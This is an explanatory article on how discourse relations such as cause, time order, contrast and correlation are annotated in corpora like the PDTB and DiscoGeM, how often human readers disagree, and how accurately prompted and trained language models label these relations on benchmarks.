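# Can language models tell causal from merely temporal or correlational discourse relations?

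## What do causal, temporal, contrastive and correlational relations between sentences mean?

A discourse relation is the link in meaning between two stretches of text, which linguists call its arguments, Arg1 and Arg2. For example, the event in one argument may cause, follow or contrast with the event in the other. A connective is a word or phrase that signals the link, such as "because", "then" or "although". The relation is explicit if the text contains a connective, and implicit if the reader has to infer the link without one. *Prompting Implicit Discourse Relation Annotation* (Yung, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman who lost her keys and therefore could not get into her office. Readers still infer the causal link when "therefore" is removed.

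Implicit relations are very common. The main English resource for studying them is the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB), a corpus of *Wall Street Journal* articles in which annotators marked relations by hand. Its third version, described in *The Penn Discourse Treebank 3.0 Annotation Manual* by Webber, Prasad and colleagues, contains 53,631 annotated items. Explicit relations outnumber implicit ones within sentences (16,905 to 6,188), but implicit relations are more common between sentences (15,544 to 7,330). Readers and language models therefore mostly have to infer how one sentence relates to the next.

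### One pair of sentences, several meanings

Take the pair "The council raised parking fees. Shop sales fell."

If the speaker joins the two sentences with "so", she claims that the higher fees brought sales down. She would contradict herself if she then added "but the fees had nothing to do with it".

If she joins them with "then", she commits herself only to the order of events, so the same addition is now consistent with what she said. Many listeners will still suspect a cause, and she may want them to, but she has not asserted one. Concluding that X caused Y only because X came first is a post hoc inference.

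"But" is odder. It presents the fall in sales as contrary to what people expected from the fee rise. Perhaps the council had promised that more expensive parking would free up spaces and bring in more shoppers. The listener has to supply that expectation, and someone who assumes that high fees hurt shops will find the sentence strange until they think of such a reason.

A speaker who joins two clauses with "and" asserts only that both things happened, but listeners usually infer more. In Wilson and Sperber's example from *Pragmatics and Time*, "John dropped the glass and it broke", a hearer normally infers that the dropping came before the breaking and caused it. They argue that neither the order nor the cause is part of the sentence's own meaning, and that the same is true when a full stop replaces "and".

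Unlike all of these, a correlational statement reports that two things vary together across many cases, without claiming that one produces the other. An example is "In towns where parking fees are higher, shop sales are lower." High fees might drive shoppers away, councils in struggling towns might raise fees to make up for lost revenue, or a recession might push fees up and sales down at once. The statement would be true under any of these explanations. It also doesn't imply an order of events, because it doesn't describe a particular fee rise.

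### The PDTB's labels

PDTB annotators give each relation a sense label from a hierarchy with four top-level classes: Temporal, Contingency, Comparison and Expansion. The second level divides these classes into more specific senses, and the third records only direction, meaning which argument plays which role. For example, Contingency.Cause.Reason is a causal relation in which Arg2 gives the cause. When a relation holds between sentences, Arg1 is the argument that comes first. Within a sentence, a subordinate clause is always Arg2, so a "because" clause is Arg2 even when it opens the sentence.

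The senses that matter most for telling cause from sequence and contrast are these:

| Class | Sense | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency | Cause.Reason | Arg2 gives the cause or reason, Arg1 the effect | Shop sales fell because the council raised parking fees. |
| Contingency | Cause.Result | Arg1 gives the cause or reason, Arg2 the effect | The council raised parking fees, so shop sales fell. |
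| Temporal | Asynchronous | One event comes before the other | The council raised parking fees. Then shop sales fell. |
| Temporal | Synchronous | The events overlap in time, wholly or partly | Shop sales fell while the council was reviewing its fees. |
| Comparison | Contrast | The text highlights at least two differences, and no expected effect fails | Shop sales fell, whereas café sales rose. |
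| Comparison | Concession | An effect that one argument leads the reader to expect fails to occur | The council raised parking fees, but shop sales held up. |

Expansion relations develop the text by adding detail, an example or a further point. The simplest is Conjunction, in which both arguments relate in the same way to a third situation. If the previous sentence was "It was a bad year for the high street", the fee rise and the fall in sales can be read as two of that year's troubles.

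Webber and colleagues use "cause" broadly, for reasons and justifications as well as for one event bringing about another. One of their examples of Result is a legal inference, that a debt counts as equity and therefore is not deductible. They use a separate label, Cause+Belief, when one argument is only evidence for a claim. For example, a writer who says that the nations of southern Africa know how to manage elephants, since their herds are thriving, is citing the herds as evidence of the knowledge, not as its cause. Even so, a model that does well on Cause has shown that it can recognise a mix of "because" relations, only some of which concern what happens when someone acts on the world.

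A connective does not always determine the relation label. "Since" can signal a reason, a time or both. When it signals both, annotators may record two senses.

Annotators had trouble distinguishing Contrast from Concession, so Webber and colleagues adopted a fixed procedure. The annotator first asks whether the text highlights at least two explicit differences. If it does not, the label is Concession. If it does, the annotator tries a paraphrase with "although" to see whether one argument denies a causal relation that the other leads one to expect. If so, the label is still Concession; otherwise it is Contrast. This procedure reduced Contrast's share of the explicit items with either label from about 75% in the second version of the PDTB to 22% in the third. Models trained on different versions therefore learn different boundaries between the two senses, and their scores on these senses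 are not directly comparable.

Research on language models also uses two other frameworks. One, Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), analyses a text as a tree in which less central units (satellites) are attached to more central ones (nuclei). The *Annotation Guidelines for Rhetorical Structure* explain that this tree reconstructs the author's plan. The RST site's *Relation Definitions* specify the effect the writer intends for each relation. For a causal relation, the writer intends the reader to recognise one situation as a cause of the other.

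Lascarides and Asher's *Segmented Discourse Representation Theory* (SDRT) gives each relation a precise logical meaning beyond the meanings of the sentences it joins. The relation Explanation entails that the second event in the text caused the first, while Narration entails that the events happened in the order in which the text describes them.

The frameworks overlap enough that relations in one can be translated into another. *Discursive Circuits* (Miao and Kan, 2025) maps the relations of RST and SDRT onto those of the PDTB, so that SDRT's Explanation becomes the PDTB's Cause.Reason.

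In all three, a label describes what a text conveys, whether or not that is true. Lascarides and Asher insist on this separation because a reader can see that one sentence about an unsolved problem in number theory elaborates another without knowing whether either is true. If a newspaper wrongly blames the parking fees for the fall in sales, the right label is still Cause.Result.

### Cause, order and expectation

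Cause and time order are logically connected, but in one direction only. In an earlier version of their theory, Lascarides and Asher, in *Discourse Relations and Defeasible Knowledge*, state the connection as an axiom:

cause(e₁, e₂) → not (e₂ before e₁)

If e₁ caused e₂, then e₂ did not happen before e₁, though the two may coincide. No axiom lets us infer causation from the order of events, and the definition of Narration explicitly does not require the first event to have caused the second.

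The order in which a text mentions events is a third thing again. Lascarides and Asher compare two texts with almost the same grammar:

- Max stood up. John greeted him.
- Max fell. John pushed him.

Readers infer that the standing up happened before the greeting, and that the push happened before the fall and caused it. The first text is in iconic order, meaning that it tells events in the order they happened. The second is anti-iconic, meaning that it tells them in reverse order.

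The explanation relies on defeasible rules, which hold unless something overrides them. One rule is that events normally happened in the order in which they are told. Another, based on knowledge of the world, is that if a text connects x falling with y pushing x, the push normally caused the fall. Only the ordering rule applies to the first text, so its conclusion stands. Both rules apply to the second text, and they conflict because the ordering rule puts the fall first, while under the axiom above an effect cannot precede its cause. The more specific rule takes precedence, just as one concludes that a penguin does not fly although birds normally do. The push therefore caused the fall, and the relation is Explanation.

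Context can override world knowledge, though. *Inferring Discourse Relations in Context*, by Lascarides, Asher and Oberlander, puts the same two sentences into a longer story. John and Max come to the edge of a cliff, and John hits Max on the back of the neck. The story continues with "Max fell. John pushed him." Max then rolls over the edge. In this version, the push comes after the fall and does not cause it.

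In their account of the switch, the blow has already explained the fall, and a further default discourages readers from going back for a second cause once a text has given a cause and its effect. This default conflicts with the rule about pushing, and neither is more specific than the other. The pattern of the text so far, which has been a plain narrative, breaks the tie.

These cases matter for testing because simple shortcuts get some of them right. One shortcut is to assume that the first event mentioned happened first and caused the next. This gives the right answer for another of Lascarides and Asher's examples, "Max switched off the light. The room was pitch dark", but the wrong one for the bare sentences about the push. A model that has only learned that pushes cause falls will get the bare pair right and the cliff story wrong. To distinguish such shortcuts from real understanding,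 a test must vary the order of telling, the order of events and the cause separately.

Concession depends on causal knowledge too, even though the PDTB classifies it under Comparison. Robaldo, Miltsakaki and Bianchini, in *Corpus-based Semantics of Concession*, describe it as a relation in which one argument creates an expectation and the other denies it. "Although it rained, the match went on" presupposes that rain normally stops matches and describes an exception. In the pairs Miao and Kan use in their experiments, "Bob is hungry, so" is followed by "he goes to the canteen", and "Bob is hungry, but" by "the canteen is closed". Both continuations depend on knowing that hungry people normally go where there is food. The outcome is the expected one after "so" but not after "but". A model without this causal knowledge would have no good basis for choosing either ending, except patterns of wording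 it had learned.

### Correlation has no label

None of the PDTB's senses means "these two things tend to occur together". The closest is Synchronous, but it applies to events that overlap in time, and a pattern across a hundred towns is not an event. Similarity, a Comparison sense, marks a likeness between two arguments rather than a correlation. The RST site's definitions and the SDRT relations that Lascarides and Asher discuss don't include a correlation relation either.

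A correlational statement is usually complete in itself ("sales are lower where fees are higher"), whereas a discourse relation joins one statement to another. If a text says "Fees are high in this town. Sales are low", an annotator can choose Conjunction or, if the writer seems to mean that the fees reduce sales, Cause. So even a perfect score on these corpora can't show that a model distinguishes a reported correlation from a reported cause. Showing that requires a different kind of test, such as giving the model a statement of association and asking whether a causal conclusion follows.

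### How researchers score models

Studies of discourse relations mainly use supervised or prompted models. A supervised model is trained on labelled examples of the task, here thousands of argument pairs that annotators labelled with senses. A prompted model is a general language model that receives the question in ordinary language, without training on the task's labelled data. For example, in their baseline test, Yung and colleagues gave GPT-4 two arguments and 14 PDTB senses, each with a typical connective, and asked it to pick a sense.

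The usual score is F1. Suppose that 20 of 100 sentence pairs are causal according to the annotators, and that a model applies the label Cause to 25 pairs, 15 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its Cause labels that are right, is 15/25, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of the true causal pairs that it found, is 15/20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

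Some papers report the same score on a scale from 0 to 100. For a task with many labels, researchers often report macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, because some labels are far more frequent than others. In the implicit test set that Yung and colleagues used, 384 of the 1,396 items with a single label are Cause, 102 are Asynchronous and 35 are Synchronous. A program that always answered "Cause" would be right on 28% of these items. Its F1 would be 0.43 for Cause and zero for the other 13 labels, so its macro F1 would be about 0.03.

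F1 also treats two logically different mistakes as equal. A text can carry a causal and a temporal relation at once. *DiscoTrack* (Bu, Levine and Zeldes, 2025), a set of discourse tests in 12 languages, illustrates this with a story in which Kim pushes Mary and Mary then falls because of the push. Yet only 67 of the 1,463 items in Yung and colleagues' test set have two labels. If the annotators chose Cause for a pair like this and a model answers Asynchronous, the answer counts as an error, although the push did come first. The model has only left out the causal relation, whereas a model that answers Cause where the text gives only a sequence has added a claim that the writer never made.

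## How do human readers label these relations, and how often do they disagree?

Researchers score models on the PDTB against labels that human annotators chose. Whether a mismatch is a mistake by the model therefore depends on how annotators choose labels and how often another careful reader would choose differently.

### How annotators label an implicit relation

An annotator reads two neighbouring sentences with no connective between them, such as "The council raised parking fees. Shop sales fell." She looks for a connective that would express the link she infers. If "so" fits best, she records it as the implicit connective and then picks the sense Cause.Result. If she thinks the writer is only reporting a sequence, she records "then" and picks Asynchronous.Precedence, which means the event in Arg1 came first. Asynchronous.Succession covers the opposite order. If she infers two relations,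 she can record a second connective with its own sense.

Webber and colleagues give examples of each. In one passage, an artist spends his days sketching passers-by. In the next sentence he goes back at night to the condemned building where he lives, and the annotators inserted "then" and chose Precedence. Another passage reports that trains should be running again by noon and quotes a railway spokesman who says there was no serious damage. There the annotators inserted "since" and chose Reason. A sentence about the price of diversifying investments received both "because" and "specifically", as the text after it gives both the reason for the price and its details.

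The connective narrows the choice of sense but does not determine it. Annotators inserted "however" 600 times for Concession and 77 times for Contrast, so they still had to apply the test that distinguishes the two.

Some pairs of sentences don't take a connective. The second sentence may already contain a phrase that expresses the relation, such as "a likely reason for the disparity is", or it may only say more about a person or thing in the first. Annotators have separate labels for these cases, and one for pairs with no relation. They nearly always found a relation, using that last label for only 283 pairs of neighbouring sentences, compared with more than 15,000 implicit relations between sentences.

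The table gives totals for the relevant senses, added up from Webber and colleagues' lists for each sense and connective. An item with two senses counts under both.

| Sense | Implicit | Explicit | Share implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause.Result | 2,835 | 516 | 85% |
| Cause.Reason | 2,950 | 1,842 | 62% |
| Asynchronous.Precedence | 1,081 | 963 | 53% |
| Asynchronous.Succession | 208 | about 1,150 | 15% |
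| Synchronous | 539 | about 1,950 | 22% |
| Contrast | 983 | 1,354 | 42% |
| Concession | 1,494 | 4,855 | 24% |

Among implicit relations in this corpus, causal labels outnumber labels for time order by more than four to one (5,785 to 1,289). A model trained on it will learn that a cause is a good guess when no connective is present. Much of the imbalance probably comes from the texts, since financial journalists explain events more often than they narrate them. Webber and colleagues may also have increased it slightly when they resolved conflicting annotations. If one of two annotations of the same implicit relation was Conjunction, they kept the other, which favours informative readings, including causal ones, over a plain "and".

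### Cause and time marked together

Annotators marked 421 of the 24,240 explicit connectives as both causal and temporal, which is about 18% of those they marked as causal. "As" and "when" account for 327 of the 421. Annotators read 96 of the 200 uses of "since" as purely causal, 93 as purely temporal and only 11 as both. "Then" is nearly always temporal, with 310 of its 339 uses labelled Precedence alone and only 13 given a Result sense.

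Prasad, Webber and Lee (2018), in *Discourse Annotation in the PDTB*, explain that in the second version of the corpus, annotators either left out what readers infer beyond "and" or attributed it to the word itself. In the third version, they label "and" as Conjunction and record the inferred relation in a separate, linked entry. This fits Wilson and Sperber's view of the dropped glass, in which the hearer infers the causal link rather than getting it from the word "and".

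The new entries give a rough measure of what readers add: across 6,402 uses of "and", annotators added a Result relation 807 times and a Precedence relation 434 times. In most of the Result cases, one event must also come before the other, yet Webber and colleagues list no combination of Result with Precedence. Annotators seem to have left out the time order once they had recorded a cause, so a missing temporal label is poor evidence that the events had no order.

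Dunietz, Levin and Carbonell built another corpus, BECauSE 2.0 (2017), around this overlap. It contains annotations of causal language and of seven other kinds of meaning that often occur alongside it, including time order and correlation. Annotators can record both a causal and a temporal meaning for the same wording. For example, "As parking fees rose, shop sales fell" reports that two things changed together, and many readers will also infer that the first change caused the second. A PDTB annotator could mark the sentence as both Synchronous and causal but would have no label for the correlation, whereas BECauSE 2.0 has one. However, its annotators work from words that express causation, so the corpus doesn't show how readers interpret two sentences with no connecting word between them.

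### How well annotators agree

*The Penn Discourse TreeBank 2.0* (Prasad, Dinesh and colleagues, 2008) reports that two annotators labelling the corpus chose the same top-level class 94% of the time, the same second-level sense 84% and the same third-level sense 80%. Cause and time order belong to different top-level classes, Contingency and Temporal, while Contrast and Concession are separated only at the second level.

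Raw percentages can flatter annotators, because two people who favour the same common label will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two readers would choose the same label if each kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

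Suppose two readers label 100 sentence pairs as "cause" or "sequence". Reader A chooses "cause" 60 times and reader B 50 times. They both choose "cause" for 40 pairs and "sequence" for 30, so their observed agreement is 0.70. By chance, they would both choose "cause" with probability 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 and both choose "sequence" with probability 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, so their expected agreement is 0.50.

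κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

Now suppose that both readers choose "cause" 80 times and still agree on 70 pairs. The agreement expected by chance rises to 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68, and kappa drops to about 0.06. The same 70% agreement is now little evidence that the readers can tell the two relations apart. Because causal labels are so common among implicit relations, raw agreement can easily mislead when researchers report it alone.

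Even experts evidently get only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement when they label implicit relations. In their study of prompting, Yung and colleagues cite kappas of 0.58 and 0.47 between experts from two earlier annotation projects, and 0.55 between expert labels and labels combined from many untrained readers. These projects used different materials, so the small differences between the figures mean little. But the combined labels match an expert's about as well as another expert's labels do.

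### What ten readers make of the same two sentences

Researchers cannot tell from a kappa score whether annotators disagree because they are careless or because a sentence allows several readings. To find out, they need many labels for the same item. For *DiscoGeM*, Scholman, Dong and colleagues (2022) had ten crowd workers label each of 6,505 implicit relations from political speeches, novels and encyclopedia articles.

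The workers first typed a connective that they thought fitted between the two sentences, then chose from a short list of less ambiguous ones, without ever seeing labels such as "Asynchronous". For example, someone who typed "however" might have to choose between "despite" (concession) and "in contrast".

Readers often disagreed. In the part of the corpus that Yung and colleagues used to test GPT-4, 909 of 1,252 items (73%) had at least two labels with two or more votes each. Cause was the most common answer for 402 items, but it was the only label with at least two votes for just 116 of them. Time order was the most common answer for 100 items and the only label with at least two votes for 27 of those.

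By contrast, only 4.9% of implicit relations in the PDTB carry two senses, according to *Multi-Lingual Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Multi-Label Hierarchical Learning* (Costa and Kosseim, 2025). A second sense in the PDTB means that the annotation records two relations as holding together, whereas in DiscoGeM it means that different people gave different answers. Two votes out of ten are enough in DiscoGeM, so two careless workers could add a sense. Still, the gap is too wide to explain by carelessness alone, and the PDTB's single labels must hide a good deal of disagreement.

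Some evidence suggests that the crowd's answers are stable. Yung, Scholman and colleagues (2024) replaced the two steps with a single choice from a fixed list for the successor corpus, *DiscoGeM 2.0*. In this list, "then" stands for precedence and "therefore" for result. To check the new method, they asked 76 of the original workers to label the same 18 items again about a year and a half later. The most common answer stayed the same for 17 items and switched between two readings that the text allowed for the other.

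DiscoGeM 2.0 adds German, French and Czech versions of many of the English texts. Before collecting labels, the team tested the connectives on short made-up examples with ten workers per language. One example, "Mary arrived at the party. Owen left immediately", was deliberately ambiguous. German workers divided about evenly between result (Owen left because of Mary), precedence (he left after she arrived) and synchronous (he left at the same moment).

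Workers also disagreed about pairs that the team intended as plain sequences. For "Sam bought new paint. He painted the living room", only half of the German workers chose precedence, whereas 90% agreed on the example of a reason. Part of this was an accident of wording, because some workers chose *hiermit* ("thereby"), apparently in the sense "with that paint". For "Michael put on his prom suit. He took a shower", which the team meant as a pair told in reverse order, several French workers chose a result or a purpose. Yung and colleagues suggest that these readers inferred a motive, since someone about to wear a new suit wants to be clean. Readers who know why people usually do such things can infer an explanation from a sequence even when the text doesn't signal one.

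The same pattern appears in the real texts. For 220 of the items translated from English, the most common French answer was Cause. For those same items, the most common German answer was Cause in 122 cases, added detail in 37 and time order in 21. The label for much the same content can thus easily shift between time order and cause. This does not show that French readers think more causally, because translators may have changed the meaning slightly and the French and German connectives may not match exactly.

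Yung and colleagues also measured how much the full sets of votes differed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no label in common). Versions of the same item in two languages differed by 0.64 to 0.71 on average, and randomly matched items by 0.83. But two simulated groups of readers of the *same* version, created by sampling twice from its votes, still differed by 0.43 on average. With only ten votes, a six-to-four split is a rough estimate of how readers in general would divide.

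Genre also affects which relations are common. In all three new languages, precedence is common in the novels, while results, reasons and purposes are more common in speeches to the European Parliament. In *Label distributions help implicit discourse relation classification*, Yung, Anuranjana and colleagues found that senses occur together in DiscoGeM in systematic patterns characteristic of the genre, which random mistakes would not produce. But individual habits also affect the labels. Four of the 37 Czech workers were largely responsible for an unusually high number of "no relation" answers.

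Each worker chooses only one connective, so someone who thinks that Owen left *after* Mary arrived and *because* she arrived has to pick one of the two. If five workers choose "then" and five choose "therefore", they could disagree about whether her arrival made him leave, or all ten could have inferred both relations and differed only over which to mention.

### Do readers supply causes by default?

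In 2005 the linguist Ted Sanders proposed what others call the causality-by-default hypothesis. He argued that readers want the most informative interpretation they can get, so they first assume that neighbouring sentences are causally related and settle for a weaker relation only if that fails. This would explain why, in several experiments, readers processed causally linked sentences faster and remembered them better, even though a causal relation is more complex than a list or sequence. If readers do lean towards causes, a model trained on their labels may learn the same bias.

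Under Murray's 1997 continuity hypothesis, readers expect each sentence of a story to continue the same line of events, and causal relations have no special status. Connectives that signal a break, such as "however", should therefore matter most. Murray found that misplacing them disrupted reading more than misplacing causal or additive connectives did.

Continuity and causality by default often make the same prediction, because a result told after its cause is both causal and continuous. Their predictions differ in two cases. When a text gives a plain sequence of events in the order they happened, continuity predicts easy reading, while causality by default predicts that readers will look for a cause first. When a reason is told after its effect ("Max fell. John pushed him"), only causality by default predicts an advantage.

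In 2012, Asr and Demberg used the PDTB to test two hypotheses: that readers expect causal relations, and that they expect continuous ones. They reasoned that writers can leave out a connective when readers already expect the relation, so expected relations should be implicit more often. Causal and continuous relations were each more likely than others to lack a connective, supporting both hypotheses.

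The newer PDTB-3 counts in the table above fit this result. When events are told in the order they happened, 85% of causal relations and 53% of temporal ones are implicit. When they are told in reverse, the figures are 62% and 15%. Causal relations are implicit more often than temporal ones in both orders, and both relations are implicit more often in forward order. The forward figures include relations inferred alongside "and", which inflates them because those clauses do have a connective, but without these relations the figures are still about 80% and 40%.

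However, this test is somewhat circular, because writers choose the connectives in a text but annotators have to infer the sense of an implicit relation. If annotators assume causes by default, they will label some merely temporal relations as causal, and the corpus will seem to contain many causal relations that writers left unmarked. The counts would look much the same if writers left causes unmarked because they expected readers to infer them.

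Reading times avoid this problem because readers don't have to choose a label. *From implicit to explicit*, a French study of forward causal and temporal relations, used self-paced reading, in which participants reveal a text piece by piece while a computer records how long they spend on each piece. It compared pairs without a connective, pairs with a specific one (*donc*, "so", for causes and *puis*, "then", for sequences) and pairs with *et* ("and"), which can suggest either.

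Readers were faster when a connective was present, but they read temporal relations just as fast as causal ones. This fits poorly with the causality-by-default hypothesis. If readers try a causal interpretation first and fall back on a temporal one, the temporal relations should have taken longer to read. The result is consistent with the continuity hypothesis, since both relations move the story forward.

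However, the specific connective helped more than *et* for temporal relations but not for causal ones, a difference that continuity alone does not predict. Readers who already expect a cause would gain little from "so" in place of "and", while "then" would show them that they need only infer a sequence.

The corpus counts suggest a preference for causal readings, but the reading times support one only indirectly. These results would fit together if readers readily infer a cause when world knowledge supplies one, as it does for the suit and the shower, but do not always start by assuming one. The French study cannot settle the question, because it tested only forward relations and the hypotheses differ most clearly on backward ones. Neither kind of evidence shows that people read every temporal relation as causal.

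### What counts as a model error when readers divide

Suppose ten readers label a sentence pair, and five choose Result, four choose Precedence and one chooses Conjunction. If the most common label counts as correct, a model that answers Precedence is marked wrong, even though four of the readers chose the same label. A reader picked at random would be marked correct only half the time. On pairs like this, a low score shows little about whether a model can tell cause from sequence.

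Yung and colleagues scored GPT-4 on DiscoGeM in two ways, against the most common label and against every label with at least two votes. The second method is fairer for a single item, but it can hide a bias. If readers split evenly between Result and Precedence on each of 100 pairs and a model answers Result for 95 of them, all 95 answers count as correct, even though the model favors Result far more than the readers do. Comparing the model's mix of answers with the readers' would reveal this bias. Some researchers also train models to predict the whole distribution of labels, or each annotator's own choices, as in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026).

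A model's answer can be wrong even when readers disagree. Suppose some readers understand a passage as "the fees rose, then sales fell" and others as "the fees rose, so sales fell". A model that answers Reason is wrong, because that label makes the fall in sales the cause of the fee rise, which none of the readers inferred. A model is also wrong if it answers Cause where nearly all readers saw only a sequence.

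Asking about order and cause separately would also help. Readers who inferred both relations would no longer appear to disagree, and a model that identified the order but missed the cause would get partial credit. Ratings of how well each connective fits, such as those in the ExpliCa test set, serve a similar purpose.

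## How accurately do models label discourse relations, and which do they confuse?

Prompted models score well below much smaller models trained to label discourse relations. This was true of ChatGPT in 2023 and still held in tests published in 2026. In the broadest test, the most notable confusion is between two vague labels, elaboration and conjunction, and the errors don't mainly involve cause and time order. Part of the gap seems to arise because prompted models haven't learned how a particular corpus uses its labels, rather than because they misread the text.

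### ChatGPT in 2023

Chan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Potential of ChatGPT on Sentence Level Relations*, tested the version of ChatGPT available in April 2023 on 11 datasets. They tried a plain multiple-choice question, a more carefully worded one, and the carefully worded one with worked examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the best of the three prompts on each test.

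| Test | Random guessing | ChatGPT | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a cause or effect (COPA) | 50.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| Choosing a cause or effect (e-CARE) | 50.0 | 79.6 | 74.6 |
| Causal links between headlines (HeadlineCause) | 20.0 | 72.7 | 83.5 |
| Time order in news (TB-Dense) | 15.0 | 27.0 | 68.7 |
| Time order in news (MATRES) | 25.8 | 47.9 | 84.0 |
| Time order of distant events (TDDMan) | 17.3 | 16.8 | 45.5 |
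| PDTB explicit relations, 4 classes | 25.7 | 86.0 | 96.7 |
| PDTB implicit relations, 4 classes | 25.5 | 44.2 | 75.7 |
| PDTB implicit relations, 11 senses | 8.8 | 24.5 | 64.6 |

ChatGPT's good causal scores and poor temporal scores come from different kinds of task. A COPA question gives an event and two possible causes, so the model never has to decide whether there is a causal link at all. For example, given that a cashier opened the cash register, the model must say whether this was because the customer searched his wallet or because he handed her money. In TB-Dense, it has to choose between six answers, including "simultaneous", "includes" and "none".

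HeadlineCause is a closer test of whether models can tell causal relations from merely temporal or correlational ones. The model is given two news headlines and must decide whether one event caused the other and, if so, which was the cause. ChatGPT got 72.7% right with the carefully worded prompt, but 36.2% when Chan and colleagues added worked examples. The examples made it better at recognising causes and effects but worse at recognising pairs with no relation. A model can therefore be very good at picking the likelier of two causes and still label unrelated pairs as causal.

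On the implicit PDTB items in the test set, ChatGPT was right 24.5% of the time, slightly less often than a program that always answered "Cause" would be. That program would be right 25.9% of the time, because 269 of the 1,039 items have the sense Cause. ChatGPT did distinguish some of the senses, since its F1 averaged over all 11 was 16.2 (out of 100), whereas the program's would be about 4.

Chan and colleagues report that ChatGPT did especially badly on implicit Concession, Synchrony, Alternative and Pragmatic Cause (a reason for a claim rather than for an event). The test set has only 17, 14, 9 and 7 examples of these, so the results are weak evidence about any one of them. When the model could not identify a relation, it sometimes replied that there was no clear relation and sometimes answered "Cause".

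### Seventeen labels for 38 corpora

Later tests cover far more than one newspaper. The DISRPT 2025 shared task, a competition in which research teams build systems for the same data, includes 38 corpora of labelled relations in 16 languages. The corpora follow six annotation frameworks, including PDTB, RST and SDRT. The organisers replaced more than 300 labels with 17 shared ones, including causal, temporal, contrast, concession, explanation, elaboration and conjunction.

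*DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that did best. Its developers took Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, removed one layer to meet the competition's size limit, and trained it on labelled pairs from all the corpora together. Along with the two arguments, the system receives the surrounding sentences, the language, the framework, the name of the corpus, and details such as whether the same person is speaking in both arguments. Its average accuracy across the corpora was 71.3%.

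Li and Carenini (2025) used the same data to test prompted models in *BeDiscovER*, a benchmark of five tasks, one of which is labelling relations. They gave each model a prompt much like DeDisCo's, with the two arguments, their context, the corpus and the list of 17 labels, and asked for a single label. They tested the models on 8,757 of the 43,716 available pairs and averaged the results over three runs.

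The table shows the accuracy of GPT-5-mini (a small OpenAI model from 2025), DeepSeek-R1 (an open reasoning model), and DeDisCo. "Low" and "high" refer to how much reasoning GPT-5-mini did before answering.

| Framework | GPT-5-mini, low | GPT-5-mini, high | DeepSeek-R1 | DeDisCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDTB | 42.9 | 47.4 | 43.7 | 79.0 |
| RST | 42.3 | 46.6 | 43.6 | 64.9 |
| Enhanced RST | 33.9 | 36.0 | 36.6 | 71.8 |
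| SDRT | 34.2 | 37.9 | 26.6 | 83.0 |
| Dependency structure | 46.1 | 51.2 | 44.3 | 77.2 |
| ISO standard | 47.3 | 56.8 | 51.4 | 72.0 |

Models without special training for reasoning generally did even worse. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 31.2% on the PDTB-style corpora. The newest models tested date from 2025 and are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, so these figures are not an upper limit on what prompted models can do.

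The figures also mix explicit and implicit relations, in proportions that differ between corpora. DeDisCo's accuracy is 97.1% on the Thai corpus, where most relations have an explicit connective, and 59.9% on the Nigerian Pidgin corpus, which has fewer connectives. GPT-5-mini at high effort scores 64.9% and 36.9% on the same two corpora. An average across corpora therefore cannot show how well a model infers relations that no connective signals.

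The PDTB row covers 14 corpora in several languages. GPT-5-mini scored 63.6% on the original English PDTB, well above its average of 47.4%. On GUM, another English corpus with PDTB-style labels, which covers many genres of speech and writing, it scored 47.4%, the same as its average. The PDTB's *Wall Street Journal* prose may be easier to label, or the model's training data may have included more of the PDTB and of writing about it. Li and Carenini point out that nobody outside the companies can check what proprietary models were trained on.

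The gap between GPT-5-mini and DeDisCo is widest in the SDRT row, and most of it comes from a single corpus of conversations between people building structures together in Minecraft. GPT-5-mini scored 27.1% on that corpus and DeDisCo scored 90.0%. On chats between players of an online board game, GPT-5-mini scored 47.6% and DeDisCo 77.0%. On a corpus of French texts, they scored 44.4% and 60.1%.

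### Elaboration and conjunction, more than cause and time

A confusion matrix shows how often a model gave each answer for each correct label. Using one, Li and Carenini found that the model handled several labels well, including elaboration, conjunction and temporal. Its most notable error was confusing elaboration with conjunction, which they note DeDisCo also does. The model also answered "elaboration", the most frequent label in the data, too often.

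In one example, a text asks "How do people look at and experience art?" and then "Which elements of specific artworks do they focus on?" The correct label is conjunction, which treats the questions as two parts of one line of enquiry. But a reader could just as easily take the second question as a more detailed version of the first and call it elaboration, so a model that chooses elaboration has not necessarily misunderstood the passage.

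Ju and colleagues also report difficulty in telling "causal" from "explanation". They give "I bought it because it was funny" as an example of a causal relation, but someone who had only the list of labels could reasonably answer "explanation", since being funny explains the purchase. A model that gives this answer may well have recognised a "because" relation and missed only which kind the annotators had in mind.

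Li and Carenini do not list cause versus time order, or contrast versus concession, among the main confusions. This is limited evidence against the idea that models mostly fail by mistaking sequences for causes, because confusions between two frequent labels can far outnumber those involving a rarer one. Suppose a test has 2,000 elaboration pairs and 200 temporal ones. A model that gets 10% of the elaboration pairs wrong makes 200 errors, while one that calls half of the temporal pairs causal makes only 100, though the second problem is far worse for anyone who cares about causes. The model Li and Carenini tested did well on the temporal label, so it is unlikely to have an error rate that high.

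The 17 labels also hide some errors. PDTB annotators distinguish Reason from Result, and Precedence from Succession, but here "causal" covers both directions of cause and "temporal" covers any relation of time. The prompt also gives the direction of the relation, so the model never has to identify which event was the cause. A model that treated falling sales as the reason the council raised its parking fees could still be marked correct for answering "causal".

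BeDiscovER also tests time order separately. On TB-Dense, one of these tests, GPT-5-mini at high effort scored 43.4, against 27.0 for ChatGPT in 2023, although the prompts differed. The best trained model in the comparison scored 70.2. GPT-5-mini could generally tell when one event came before or after another, but it struggled when the events overlapped, when one took place during the other, and when they happened at the same time. It correctly answered 88.2% of questions that need arithmetic with dates and times.

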